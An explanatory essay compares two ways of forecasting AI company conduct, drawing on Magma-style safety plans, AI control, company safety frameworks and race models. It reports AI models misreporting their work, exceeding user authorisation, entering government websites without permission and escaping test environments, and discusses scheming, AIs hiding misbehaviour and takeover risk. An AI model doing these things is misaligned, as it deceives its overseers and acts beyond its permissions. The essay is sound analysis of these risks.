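# Predicting AI companies: the responsible-developer model and the incentive model compared

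## Two ways to predict what an AI company will do

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and anyone planning for the risks of those systems has to predict how the companies will behave. A regulator does this when deciding what to leave to voluntary promises, and a safety researcher does it when designing a precaution that only a company could put into practice. People make these predictions in two different ways, which differ, for example, on whether a company will delay releasing a new AI model if its safeguards are not ready.

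Some analysts start from the goal. They imagine a developer that above all wants to avoid a catastrophe, work out what it would do, and then allow for the ways in which a real company falls short. That developer delays, unless it thinks that waiting would hand the lead to someone more careless. This is the responsible-developer model: an analysis that begins with what a developer aiming to minimise catastrophic risk would do and treats real companies as departures from it. (Several strategic analyses since 2022 even give a fictional leading company a name, Magma.)

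Other analysts use the incentive model, which predicts a company's behaviour from money, competition, careers, internal politics and its own past. They ask what six weeks of delay would cost in sales, whether a rival is about to launch, whether the person who wants to wait outranks the person who wants to ship, and what the company did last time. Mathematical models of an AI race are the simplest form of this approach. These analysts expect a delay when waiting would do the company little harm or when releasing would do it a lot, for example soon after a scandal. Otherwise, they expect the company to ship with the safeguards it has.

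Incentives can favour caution, so the incentive model need not be cynical. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He reports that those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. This plan fits the responsible-developer model, but it works through career and competitive incentives. Amodei also grants that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom. The two models make different predictions only where a company's goal and the pressures on it favour different actions.

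In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont's (2026) Associated Press report, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. According to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the company's tests showed that the model did not always report accurately what it had done and sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised.

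Both models can explain that decision, and both could also have explained a launch. The decision looks like that of a responsible developer, but OpenAI also had an incentive to wait, because a launch that went wrong then would have been very damaging. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington the day after the announcement. If OpenAI had shipped anyway, an incentive analyst could have pointed to competition, since Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day of the announcement. A responsible-developer analyst could have replied that rivals had forced a careful company to launch.

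### The companies and their written rules

Five companies recur in arguments of this kind. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has released many of its models for anyone to download. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes Grok, in 2023. In the incentive model, the most important difference between these companies is their source of revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI and little else, whereas Google and Meta had large advertising businesses long before they released chatbots.

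All five have published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards those capabilities require. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted twelve such frameworks in December 2025. Many of their promises are if-then commitments: if a model reaches capability X, the company will have safeguard Y in place or delay work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a developer that must tighten security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time if its model proves able to meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

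According to METR, all five companies' frameworks state conditions for holding back a deployment, and all but xAI's state conditions for halting development. The wording varies a good deal. Meta's framework requires the company to stop development if a model reaches a critical level of risk that Meta cannot mitigate. Among its conditions for deployment, xAI requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in a biology and chemistry test, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". Someone using the responsible-developer model will read these documents for the thresholds, while someone using the incentive model will look first at who decides.

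Companies also publish a system card, or model card, with most major models, describing the tests they ran and the risks they found. An outsider can compare the tests a company promised in its framework with those it reports in the card. The company writes both documents, which limits what the comparison can reveal.

A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* noted that many of the promised measures are voluntary. It cited a study in which companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but a company can rewrite its framework. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's RSP, from 1.0 in September 2023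 to 3.4. People still dispute who foresaw the most contested change to the RSP.

### Advice, plans and forecasts

Some of the disagreement over the two models comes from confusing advice about what a company should do with predictions of what it will do. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected comments from academics. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it strange that anyone would debate the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. This comment is advice, so a company that released a faulty AI model would not prove it wrong.

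A plan differs from a prediction. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for the AI Futures Project that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. Development should resume if, and only if, the negotiation fails and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. This plan could be valuable to people willing to follow it, even if they are rare. Much responsible-developer writing similarly works out what a company that wants to behave well should prepare for, and it need not estimate how many such companies exist.

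A forecast is a claim about behaviour that can turn out to be wrong. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a six-week delay to a new model, and Amodei left open the possibility of a longer one if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). A forecast about that model would be "Anthropic will release it to the public before 1 March 2027, with 70 per cent probability" (the number is only an illustration). By March anyone will be able to check whether the release happened.

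Speakers switch from one use to another within a few sentences. In the Science Media Centre's collection, Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called for regulation led by governments, which is advice, and added that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change follows. The second remark is a claim about how companies behave, which can be checked against their record. Mixing the uses does harm. People who read a plan as a forecast expect good conduct because someone has described it well, while those who take an incentive forecast as advice excuse a company by saying any other would have done the same.

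### Judging companies by conduct or by position

The choice between the two models came up in nearly these terms in the spring of 2024. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) announced a website that listed actions AI companies should take for safety and scored the companies against the list. This scorecard applies the responsible-developer model, because it starts from good conduct and measures how far each company is from it.

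On 2 May a commenter, Linch, asked how much weight to give to companies doing "kind of reasonable" things compared with their "overall incentives and positions in the ecosystem". The site rated OpenAI and Anthropic as the least bad on their activities. Linch thought their position was "just really bad for safety" in terms of incentives because, unlike a laboratory inside a large technology company, they lacked other sources of revenue. Linch made a similar point about individual pay in a footnote: Google DeepMind's employees hold stock in Google's parent company, so most of the variation in their earnings would not come from AI, at least in the short term. Linch also mentioned Meta's alleged strategy of turning language models into a cheap commodity, another kind of position that a list of good practices would not capture.

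The comment was part of a discussion of Google's security that exposed a weakness of scoring by conduct. Another commenter, Dan H, argued that Google protected its assets better than OpenAI or Anthropic did. Stein-Perlman shared the impression but found it hard to assess a company's security with objective criteria based on public information. Companies therefore tend to score well for what outsiders can see. Judging by position can miss changes in conduct, since Google's other revenue stays the same whether its laboratory behaves well or badly this year. An analyst who looks only at position has no reason to revise a ranking after a surprise.

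Linch asked a question and made no forecast, but each answer implies a prediction. If position is the better guide, Google DeepMind's safety practices should have held up better than those of OpenAI and Anthropic as competition grew. If conduct in 2024 is the better guide, the two companies with the highest scores should have stayed ahead.

### What counts as a successful prediction

A correct prediction counts in favor of a model if someone wrote it down beforehand, it could have turned out false, and it differs from what the other model implies. "AI companies will feel commercial pressure" fails the second condition because no event would contradict it. "OpenAI will publish a system card with its next major model" could turn out false, but it fails the third condition because supporters of both models would expect it.

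A little probability explains the last condition. When a company delays a release, the odds between the two models shift by the ratio

P(delay | responsible-developer model) ÷ P(delay | incentive model).

Suppose an analyst using the responsible-developer model had put the chance of a delay at 90 per cent and an analyst using the incentive model had put it at 30 per cent. A delay would then triple the odds in favour of the responsible-developer model, and a release on schedule would divide them by seven (0.1 ÷ 0.7). If both analysts had said 80 per cent, neither outcome would change the odds.

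A model that fits every outcome fails by the same arithmetic. The probabilities of "delay" and "no delay" must add up to one, so an analyst who could explain either equally well has in effect given each 50 per cent. That analyst is never badly wrong, but scores worse than anyone who gave 90 per cent to the correct outcome. Both models are easy to misuse in this way. A company has many incentives, so an analyst can always find one that fits after the event, such as pressure from an investor, a regulator or unhappy employees. An analyst using the responsible-developer model can likewise explain any early release as a response to competition.

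A prediction must also be specific enough to fail, which is harder than it sounds. In the September case, the Associated Press reported a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* described a choice not to release the model. Anthropic's announcement in November covered several decisions. CyberScoop reported a pause in public release and limits on employees' use of the model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the company had postponed pre-training, the first large stage of training, for its next model until at least January. A forecaster who had written only "Anthropic will delay" could have claimed success on any of these decisions.

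Philosophers disagree about whether it matters when a prediction was made, so the insistence on dates needs some defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines predictivism as the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it afterwards. Someone who doubts predictivism as a general principle can still object to a retrodiction, an explanation offered after the event but presented as a forecast. *State of the field*, a 2013 review of why novel prediction matters, discusses a scientist who "predicts" data already in hand and quotes the judgment that lying about this is "akin to fabricating experimental results".

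Most retrodiction is probably honest, and psychology is more relevant to it than philosophy. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as having been more foreseeable than it was. *Postdiction*, a review article, gives the well-known example of people who, after President Nixon's surprise visit to China, overestimated how well they had predicted the restoration of US-China relations. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a count of more than 800 published articles on the bias, covering subjects such as elections, medical malpractice and accident investigation.

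Asking people to set the outcome aside does not reliably help. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (2022) reports an experiment in which participants judged the likelihood of outcomes they already knew, both with hindsight and as if the event had not yet happened. Two weeks later, they judged again as if it had not yet happened. Participants whose previous judgment had been made with hindsight gave the true outcome an average probability of 63 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for those whose previous judgment had been made as if before the event.

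The parts of hindsight bias don't always appear together. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* measured three parts separately and found that outcomes seemed less foreseeable and less inevitable afterwards, the reverse of the usual finding. But people still showed the usual memory bias, recalling their own expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been. Memory is the part that matters for judging forecasts about AI companies, and it is why a dated document is more trustworthy than even a sincere recollection.

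Dated documents can also mislead, because people have written so much about these companies that someone will have predicted almost anything. After an event, people quote the post that happened to be right, so any assessment of its author has to count the wrong predictions as well as the correct ones.

Seven episodes are documented well enough for this test: the release decisions of 2019 to 2025, OpenAI's Superalignment safety team, the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, the companies' choice of safety research, Anthropic's promise to pause, the promises made to governments, and the restraint of 2026. The sample is small, comes from five companies, and consists of events that are not independent. OpenAI's delay in September and Anthropic's in November both followed a summer in which, according to CyberScoop, models from several companies escaped their testing environments. If Amodei is right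 that companies copy each other's safety practices to win recruits, two companies doing the same thing may count as little more than one observation.

The episodes are also famous, which makes them a biased sample, because broken promises make news and kept ones usually don't. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution because they saw early warning signs or could not rule out that new models had crossed a dangerous threshold. The responsible-developer model predicts such decisions, but a list of well-known controversies will tend to omit them.

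## Analyses that start from a responsible developer

Analysts have assumed a harder situation for the responsible developer in each new analysis. In 2022 they assumed it had a comfortable lead over its rivals. By early 2025 they no longer assumed a lead, and one researcher was planning for a company where only ten people worried much about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

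### A company with time to spare

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, invented the company Magma in 2022 for an analysis of how ordinary training methods could lead to an AI takeover. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky borrowed it for a series of "nearcasts", in which he tried to answer strategic questions about transformative AI as if it were about to arrive in a world much like today's. Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that speeds up science and technology enough to make the world unfamiliar. His nearcast on alignment, the problem of making AI behave as intended, is *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022).

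In Karnofsky's scenario, Magma has good reason to think that it can build transformative AI within a year by rewarding an AI, over a wide range of tasks, for behaviour that human supervisors approve of. It also has between six months and two years in which it can take extra precautions with little chance that someone else deploys a comparable system first. This could be because Magma has more money or talent than its rivals, or because they are equally cautious.

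In the scenario, if Magma simply followed the default method, it would end up with AI that tries to overpower humanity. Punishing bad behaviour would not reliably fix this, since an AI might learn only to hide such behaviour until it could succeed.

Magma therefore has to weigh action risk, the chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe, against inaction risk, the chance that someone less careful causes one while Magma holds back. Its overall goal is to make a catastrophe from careless developers less likely without causing one itself. Making money is not part of that goal, although Magma may sell products that help achieve it.

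Safe and powerful AI could help a great deal by patching security holes before misaligned systems found them, doing alignment research that Magma could share with competitors, and helping governments check whether others were keeping an agreement. So most of the nearcast is about getting AI that Magma could trust with such work. Ideally the AI would want what people would want if they fully understood the situation, but nobody knows how to train for that. Karnofsky suggests also aiming for honesty, corrigibility (the AI lets people alter it or shut it down) and legibility (it explains its work well enough for people to learn from it), though none of these is easy to train either.

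The work begins with accurate reinforcement. If supervisors reward code that only looks right, they teach the AI to fool them. To avoid this, Magma might break a task into pieces small enough to check, or have one AI argue against another. It should then search for unusual situations that lead the AI to misbehave, and train the misbehaviour away. Meanwhile, it should fix the security holes and human weaknesses that a misaligned AI could exploit.

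Testing matters most for predicting a company's conduct. Magma might spend 100 times the normal effort examining code that its usual checks had passed as safe. It might also spend $10 million on a virtual environment, give an AI the chance to seize control there, and promise not to penalise it for doing so. An AI with the goal of gaining power would then have some reason to reveal it. If an audit finds a problem, Karnofsky thinks Magma should probably do more than correct the behaviour. It should conclude that its methods are failing, look for fundamental improvements and warn others. With strong enough evidence, it should argue for slowing AI development everywhere.

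In a companion piece on deployment, Karnofsky divides the period that follows into phases. While Magma cannot yet trust its most powerful AI, its central task is alignment. It should also tighten security, explore deals with rivals (including mergers) and produce evidence about the danger for everyone to use. Once its AI is both transformative and trustworthy, Magma should release defensive products, stay ahead of less careful developers and pass on its safety methods. After the threat from misaligned AI has faded, the main worry is that people will misuse AI that works as intended. Karnofsky does not rank the tasks within each phase, because the right order depends too much on the details. An imaginary international agency helps throughout by monitoring AI projects. Karnofsky assumes that the agency and Magma are good actors who trust each other.

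Karnofsky allows that Magma might, as a last resort, deploy a system with a real chance of causing a catastrophe if others were about to deploy something worse. He wants a high bar for this, since anyone in that position will be biased towards thinking the world is better off if they act first. This exception makes his analysis harder to use as a prediction, because a company that had never cared about the risk could give the same justification.

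### A company in the middle of the pack

In January 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a plan for a much more constrained Magma. This Magma's sole objective is to minimise the risk that AI systems, or people using them, overthrow democratic governments, "even if advancing this goal requires dangerous actions". It is only within a few months of the most advanced developers. Clymer assumes that AI will be able to automate AI research within three years, that vastly superhuman AI could follow within another year, and that nobody yet knows how hard it will be to make such systems safe.

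Clymer sees three ways Magma's part in the story could end. Magma might build AI researchers at least as capable and trustworthy as its own staff and hand the work over to them. It might join a long coordinated pause (for example, more than four months), which Clymer prefers if it is achievable. Or it might "self-destruct" by slowing down alone and letting others overtake it.

Although Magma cares only about safety, Clymer argues that it should first build more capable AI at close to its maximum speed. It should do this until AI makes research on AI software about three times as fast as it was with 2024 systems, a figure Clymer calls fairly arbitrary. Safety work in this period should not slow Magma by more than about 5 per cent. Clymer reasons that AI is probably not yet capable enough to pose much extreme risk, and that competitors would not slow down just because Magma did. Moving fast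 would also bring Magma money, influence, better demonstrations of danger and more capable AI to do safety research.

Magma should spend most of its safety resources on preparing for later systems, since the dangers of present ones are small by comparison. Clymer ranks the preparations:

1. Raise awareness of the risks, by publishing investigations of misalignment and saying plainly what is coming.
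2. Get ready to use AI for safety research. If AI made this research ten times faster for eight months, those months would hold more than six years of progress, so it would be a waste to reach them without good ways of checking the results.
3. Prepare extreme security, especially for model weights. Some measures, such as security features built into chips, take years and need the cooperation of hardware companies and governments.

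After AI has sped up research that much, slowing down becomes more attractive, because Magma's systems are more dangerous and there is more political will to act. If a coordinated pause looks plausible, Magma should always choose it. Otherwise its choice depends mainly on its position in the race. A company among the leaders should stay there and automate its research, partly because it can still self-destruct later. A company that is falling behind should move its computing power and staff to safety work while it still has influence. It should also campaign for government action. Giving up its own chances in the race would make the campaign more credible, because officials might otherwise suspect a company in second place of wanting to slow the leader so it can catch up.

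A commenter thought this Magma sounded most like Anthropic. The resemblance shows how little an outsider can learn from the first stage of the plan. In that stage, a company following the plan and a company that mainly wanted to win would both build as fast as they could, release products to attract revenue and investment, look after their public relations and spend modestly on safety. They should differ in what they say about extreme risk and in how early they prepare their security. Clymer found no company saying clearly that developers might, within four years, build AI able to overpower humanity.

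### Why the ideal may be out of reach

Many people in AI safety had hoped that companies would have to produce a high-assurance safety case before going further. This is a structured, auditable argument that a system is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. In January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, argued that companies were unlikely to make such safety cases if AI progress was fast. He suggested, as an example of a suitable standard, a total risk below 0.25 per cent over the company's lifetime. He gave the leading companies less than a 20 per cent chance of meeting it if, within four years, they built AI that beat top human experts at virtually any task a person can do remotely.

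Security is one obstacle. The company would have to stop the world's most capable states from stealing its models even when those states made the theft a top priority, and Greenblatt thought no company was likely to manage that in time.

The other main obstacle is scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while working towards its own. Greenblatt thought there was about a 15 per cent chance that the evidence would be favourable enough for him to put the probability of scheming as low as 3 per cent. Even then, the company would need a further argument that cut the risk about thirteenfold. That argument might rest on AI control, which means monitoring and restricting an AI so that it cannot do serious harm even if it tries. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 40 per cent chance that even a tenfold improvement from control would be too expensive for a competitive company.

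AI could do some of the safety research. Greenblatt estimated that this might add the equivalent of six years of work under optimistic assumptions, but about five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need their own safety cases.

A company without a safety case would not necessarily stop. Greenblatt expected no company to pause alone for lack of one, because the pause would probably last many years and end the company's time at the frontier. In many circumstances he would not want a more responsible company to stop, because it could use its AI to reduce the danger from others. He added that the heads of less responsible companies would probably tell themselves the same thing. He thought some companies might pause if their leaders and staff believed the risk was above 50 per cent, but probably not if they believed it was 5 per cent a year.

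This is an advance prediction, and a fairly bold one given how many people expected Anthropic to pause. Greenblatt started from the responsible developer's standard and concluded that competition would force the more responsible companies to behave much like the rest. If that is right, the responsible-developer model's predictions differ from the incentive model's only where caution requires little sacrifice, where a company has a large lead, or where the evidence of danger is overwhelming.

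### Ten people on the inside

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, sorted the possible situations by how much caution they allow. *Ten people on the inside*, also from January 2025, has four:

- In the safety case regime, the developer wants less than a 1 per cent chance that its AI escapes in the first year of deployment, and less than 5 per cent if the AI tries quite hard to defeat the safeguards.
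- A rushed reasonable developer cares about the risk but is in too much of a hurry to be that careful.
- A rushed unreasonable developer is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them.
- In an existential war, the developer is as afraid of losing to an enemy as it is of an AI takeover, and so accepts much more risk.

Shlegeris thought competition would probably prevent developers from holding themselves to the strictest standard. The essay is mostly about one version of the unreasonable developer, a company that talks about AI risk now and then but does not take misalignment seriously. Ten of its employees do take it seriously, but they have little political capital, and the company tolerates them as long as that is less trouble than firing them.

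The ten people have the same aims Magma would have: gather evidence of danger, stop the AI from escaping, and work towards a model that people could trust with more responsibility. But they work under tighter limits. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them with 3 per cent of the company's computing power. Their safeguards also can't make other teams' work harder, because the company will undo any that do. They can use complicated methods if they handle the complications themselves.

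Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments that almost anything useful would affect other people's work. He later conceded that the group might manage to monitor the company's internal AI use after the fact. Shah also disputed the 3 per cent figure and guessed 0.3 per cent instead. He reasoned that ten people would be 1 per cent of perhaps 1,000 researchers, and that a company would probably give less than that share to work it valued less. Another commenter suggested that a company might stop hiring people who worry about misalignment if they kept causing trouble. These predictions are about office politics and rely very little on the idea of a responsible developer.

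### Buying safety with usefulness

By 2026 Shlegeris was less keen on this plan and more interested in pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, which he wrote that year, sets out an idea he often uses. In this model, a developer will give up only so much of an AI's usefulness for safety, and it picks the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. Outsiders can then help by inventing safeguards that reduce usefulness less or by persuading the developer to give up more.

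There are two ways to arrive at this model. The first assumes that the developer shares the analyst's values and beliefs but cannot slow down much, perhaps because a dangerous competitor is a year behind. Safety might then mean the chance that the developer's own AI causes no catastrophe, and usefulness the chance that nobody else's AI does. Such a developer will choose efficiently without outside pressure. If it already weighs the two risks correctly, pressing it to put more into safety would make things worse. Safeguards that sacrifice less usefulness still help. Research that makes its AI more capable also helps, because a developer that has made more progress can be more cautious, although Shlegeris notes that such advances tend to leak to competitors.

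The other route is limited political will. The developer cares less about the risk than the analyst does, but some people can pressure it, for instance valuable employees who might quit. If the developer will accept changes up to a fixed total cost and lets those employees choose them, they will pick the set that reduces risk the most within that limit, and the result is again efficient.

The responsible-developer model fails when the company is trying to satisfy people with different beliefs or priorities, such as the public, a government or staff who have not thought much about the issue. The company then adopts whatever satisfies them with the least effort. An outside risk assessor has to concentrate on arguments that its own audience will accept, and a law that specifies particular safeguards has to do so in advance and survive lobbying.

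A legal limit on total risk would avoid much of this, but Shlegeris doubts that governments will set one that works. He expects companies to impose roughly a 10 or 20 per cent risk of AI takeover each year, and a government that believed this would take far more drastic action than arguing over a threshold. If a company does meet such a limit, he will almost certainly think the risk assessment is wrong.

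An example with invented figures shows how much the two kinds of company can differ. In it, a company chooses among four measures whose effects add together.

| Measure | Cost | Fall in the chance of catastrophe | Critics it satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor AI agents used inside the company | $10 million | 5 percentage points | 5% |
| Protect model weights from theft | $20 million | 4 percentage points | 10% |
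| Put a stricter filter on the public chatbot | $10 million | 1 percentage point | 40% |
| Appoint an ethics board that reports every year | $20 million | none | 30% |

Monitoring is the cheapest way to reduce risk, at $2 million per percentage point, compared with $5 million for protecting the weights and $10 million for the filter. With $10 million to spend, a rushed reasonable developer buys monitoring and cuts the risk by 5 percentage points, while a company that wants to quiet its critics buys the filter and cuts it by 1.

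If the budget triples, the reasonable developer adds protection for its weights, which brings its total to 9 points. The other company adds the ethics board, which brings the share of critics it has satisfied to 70 per cent but does not reduce its risk any further. Halving the cost of monitoring would not change this company's choices at either budget, but critics who understood monitoring and asked for it would. Shlegeris says that concerned people can try to direct employees' anger towards the most valuable measures, but warns that this could be clumsy in practice. He also favours techniques that outsiders can check even when the company is not sincere about them, which is one reason for his interest in AI control.

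### The theorem of the second best

All of this advice starts from an ideal and then adjusts for a company that falls short of it. But when a company cannot do everything Magma would do, doing as much of it as possible can be the wrong choice. This follows from a result that the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in 1956. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens 2019) argues that their mathematics applies beyond economics, wherever people have to trade several goods off against one another.

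Let x₁ to xₙ be the amounts of various precautions, let F(x₁, …, xₙ) measure how good the result is, and let G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 describe the limit on what the company can do. Write Fᵢ and Gᵢ for the effect on F and G of a small increase in precaution i. At the best achievable point,

Fᵢ ÷ Fₙ = Gᵢ ÷ Gₙ for every precaution i.

A company has the best mix of precautions only when the rate at which one can replace another without loss of safety equals the rate at which the company can convert one into the other. If the company could cut monitoring slightly and use the freed resources for security that adds more safety than the cut removes, its mix is not yet the best.

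Suppose something stops the company from meeting this condition for the first precaution, so that F₁ ÷ Fₙ = k × G₁ ÷ Gₙ, where k is not 1. Solving the problem again with that restriction puts an extra factor, generally not equal to 1, into the conditions for all the other precautions. The company could still meet the original conditions for those precautions, but that would usually no longer give the best result. The exception is when F and G are separable, which means, roughly, that the precautions do not affect one another's value or cost.

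Clymer's priorities illustrate how precautions can affect one another. Magma secures its weights and also builds very capable AI to do safety research. If a company with poor security copied only the second part, that AI might be stolen.

Pausing raises a similar problem. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if Magma and a careless rival both race, 5 per cent if both slow down, and 25 per cent if only Magma slows down (these numbers are also invented). If the rival will not slow down, slowing down brings Magma closer to the ideal but raises the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 25 per cent. With other numbers, slowing down alone would help, and comparing Magma with the ideal cannot show which case is real.

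The theorem of second best is narrower than people often suppose. It does not apply merely because a company has a smaller safety budget, since the company can still balance its precautions by the same rule. Wiens points out that some constraints lead to the adjustments one would expect. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, adds that the result concerns the ratios at which goods trade off, so the best achievable amount of a particular good may still match the ideal amount. He thinks that getting as close as possible to the ideal may well be right when goods are valuable in themselves, contribute separately to the total and are always better in larger amounts.

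Economists have also argued about what to do when nobody knows which way to adjust. Yew-Kwang Ng proposed following the ideal rule. Lipsey replied in *Generality Versus Context Specificity* that Ng's own assumptions favour leaving things as they are, whatever the starting point. He added that more realistic assumptions favour no particular choice, so an adviser has to know the specific situation.

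For AI companies, this matters most for pausing, sharing research and staying at the frontier, because the value of these actions depends heavily on what rivals do. Monitoring an AI for escape attempts is probably worthwhile at almost any company. In either case, the theorem doesn't predict whether a company will choose the best action. A company that wants to satisfy its critics is maximising something other than F, so no adjustment to Magma's plan will predict its behaviour.

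### What readers could fairly expect

Karnofsky described what Magma would ideally do, and listed how cautious key actors would be among his most important uncertainties. He also wrote that the world seemed to need some counterforce to normal market dynamics, which suggests he did not expect companies to behave like Magma. Clymer called his plan an informal summary of a worldview and said readers should not take it as a polished recommendation. Both works are plans or benchmarks, so a company behaving recklessly would not prove them wrong.

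But even a plan involves some forecasting, because its writer has to judge which situations are likely enough to matter. Shlegeris worried that too much planning assumed a responsible developer with a substantial lead. Greenblatt thought that some people supported Anthropic because they believed it would pause if it could not show that its AI was safe. That belief was a forecast, whether or not the plans' writers intended to make one.

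Some expectations that a reader could fairly take from these works would be surprising in a company that cared only about winning:

- The company protects its model weights well before the most capable thieves come after them.
- It publishes evidence that its own models are misaligned, and treats a bad test result as a reason to change its methods and warn others.
- It seeks agreements with rivals early, including agreed triggers for slowing down.
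- If it has a long lead, it uses some of that lead for extra precautions before deploying its most powerful AI.

Other expectations fit a company that wants to win just as well:

- Without a long lead, the company builds more capable AI at close to full speed, at least until AI is greatly accelerating AI research.
- It does not stop on its own merely because it cannot prove that its AI is safe.
- Where only a few employees care about the risk, the safeguards that last are cheap and cause other teams little trouble.
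- Where the pressure comes from outside, the company favours the safeguards that outsiders notice and understand.

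## Analyses that start from incentives, careers and company history

An analyst using the incentive model tries to predict what Magma would do without knowing Magma's goals, by looking for pressures that would push almost anyone running the company in the same direction.

### Competition

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which every team wants to avoid a disaster but skips some precautions anyway. Each team has some capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

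A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) give the example that if e is 0.4, a company regards a rival's victory as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by taking its own safety below s − D. It has two options:

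- It can stay behind. The leader's AI works with probability s, so the second team can expect (1 − e)s.
- It can undercut the leader. It then wins with safety just below s − D, and can expect almost s − D.

Undercutting the leader is worthwhile when s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D ÷ e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to D ÷ e without being undercut, or complete safety if D is at least as large as e. A leader that exceeded this limit would lose the race, while one that stayed below it would take risks it didn't need to take to win. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

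If the leader is ahead by 0.2, a fifth of the capability a team would give up for complete safety, and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The second team can expect a payoff of 0.2 if it stays behind (0.5 × 0.4) and no more than that if it undercuts the leader on safety (0.4 − 0.2), so it stays behind. If the leader tried for safety of 0.6, the second team could expect 0.3 by staying behind and almost 0.4 by undercutting, so it would undercut. With the same lead, the leader would choose safety of 0.2 if enmity were 1, and complete safety if enmity were 0.2.

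This calculation uses only the second team's payoffs. How careful the leader can be depends on how badly the second team wants to win, so an analyst who studies only the leader's values will miss much of what limits its caution. The model predicts that a company becomes less careful as a rival catches up, even if nobody at the company changes their mind about the risk.

Armstrong and colleagues also averaged the danger over all the capabilities that the teams might have. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

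| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In these examples, adding teams or increasing the enmity between them always raises the danger. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about the standings. A team in that position cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would win it anything, whereas two teams that know they are almost level both have a strong reason to cut.

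These results depend heavily on the assumptions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two companies choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In that model, secrecy is harmful because hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The companies can race forever if the risk of disaster is low, but a high risk rules out racing.

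*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about risk. In its model, a catastrophe harms every player equally, whoever causes it. That harm cancels out when a player compares moving first with letting a rival move first, so greater risk doesn't deter players from racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) changes another assumption, so that rivals see a company's internal capabilities only after a delay.

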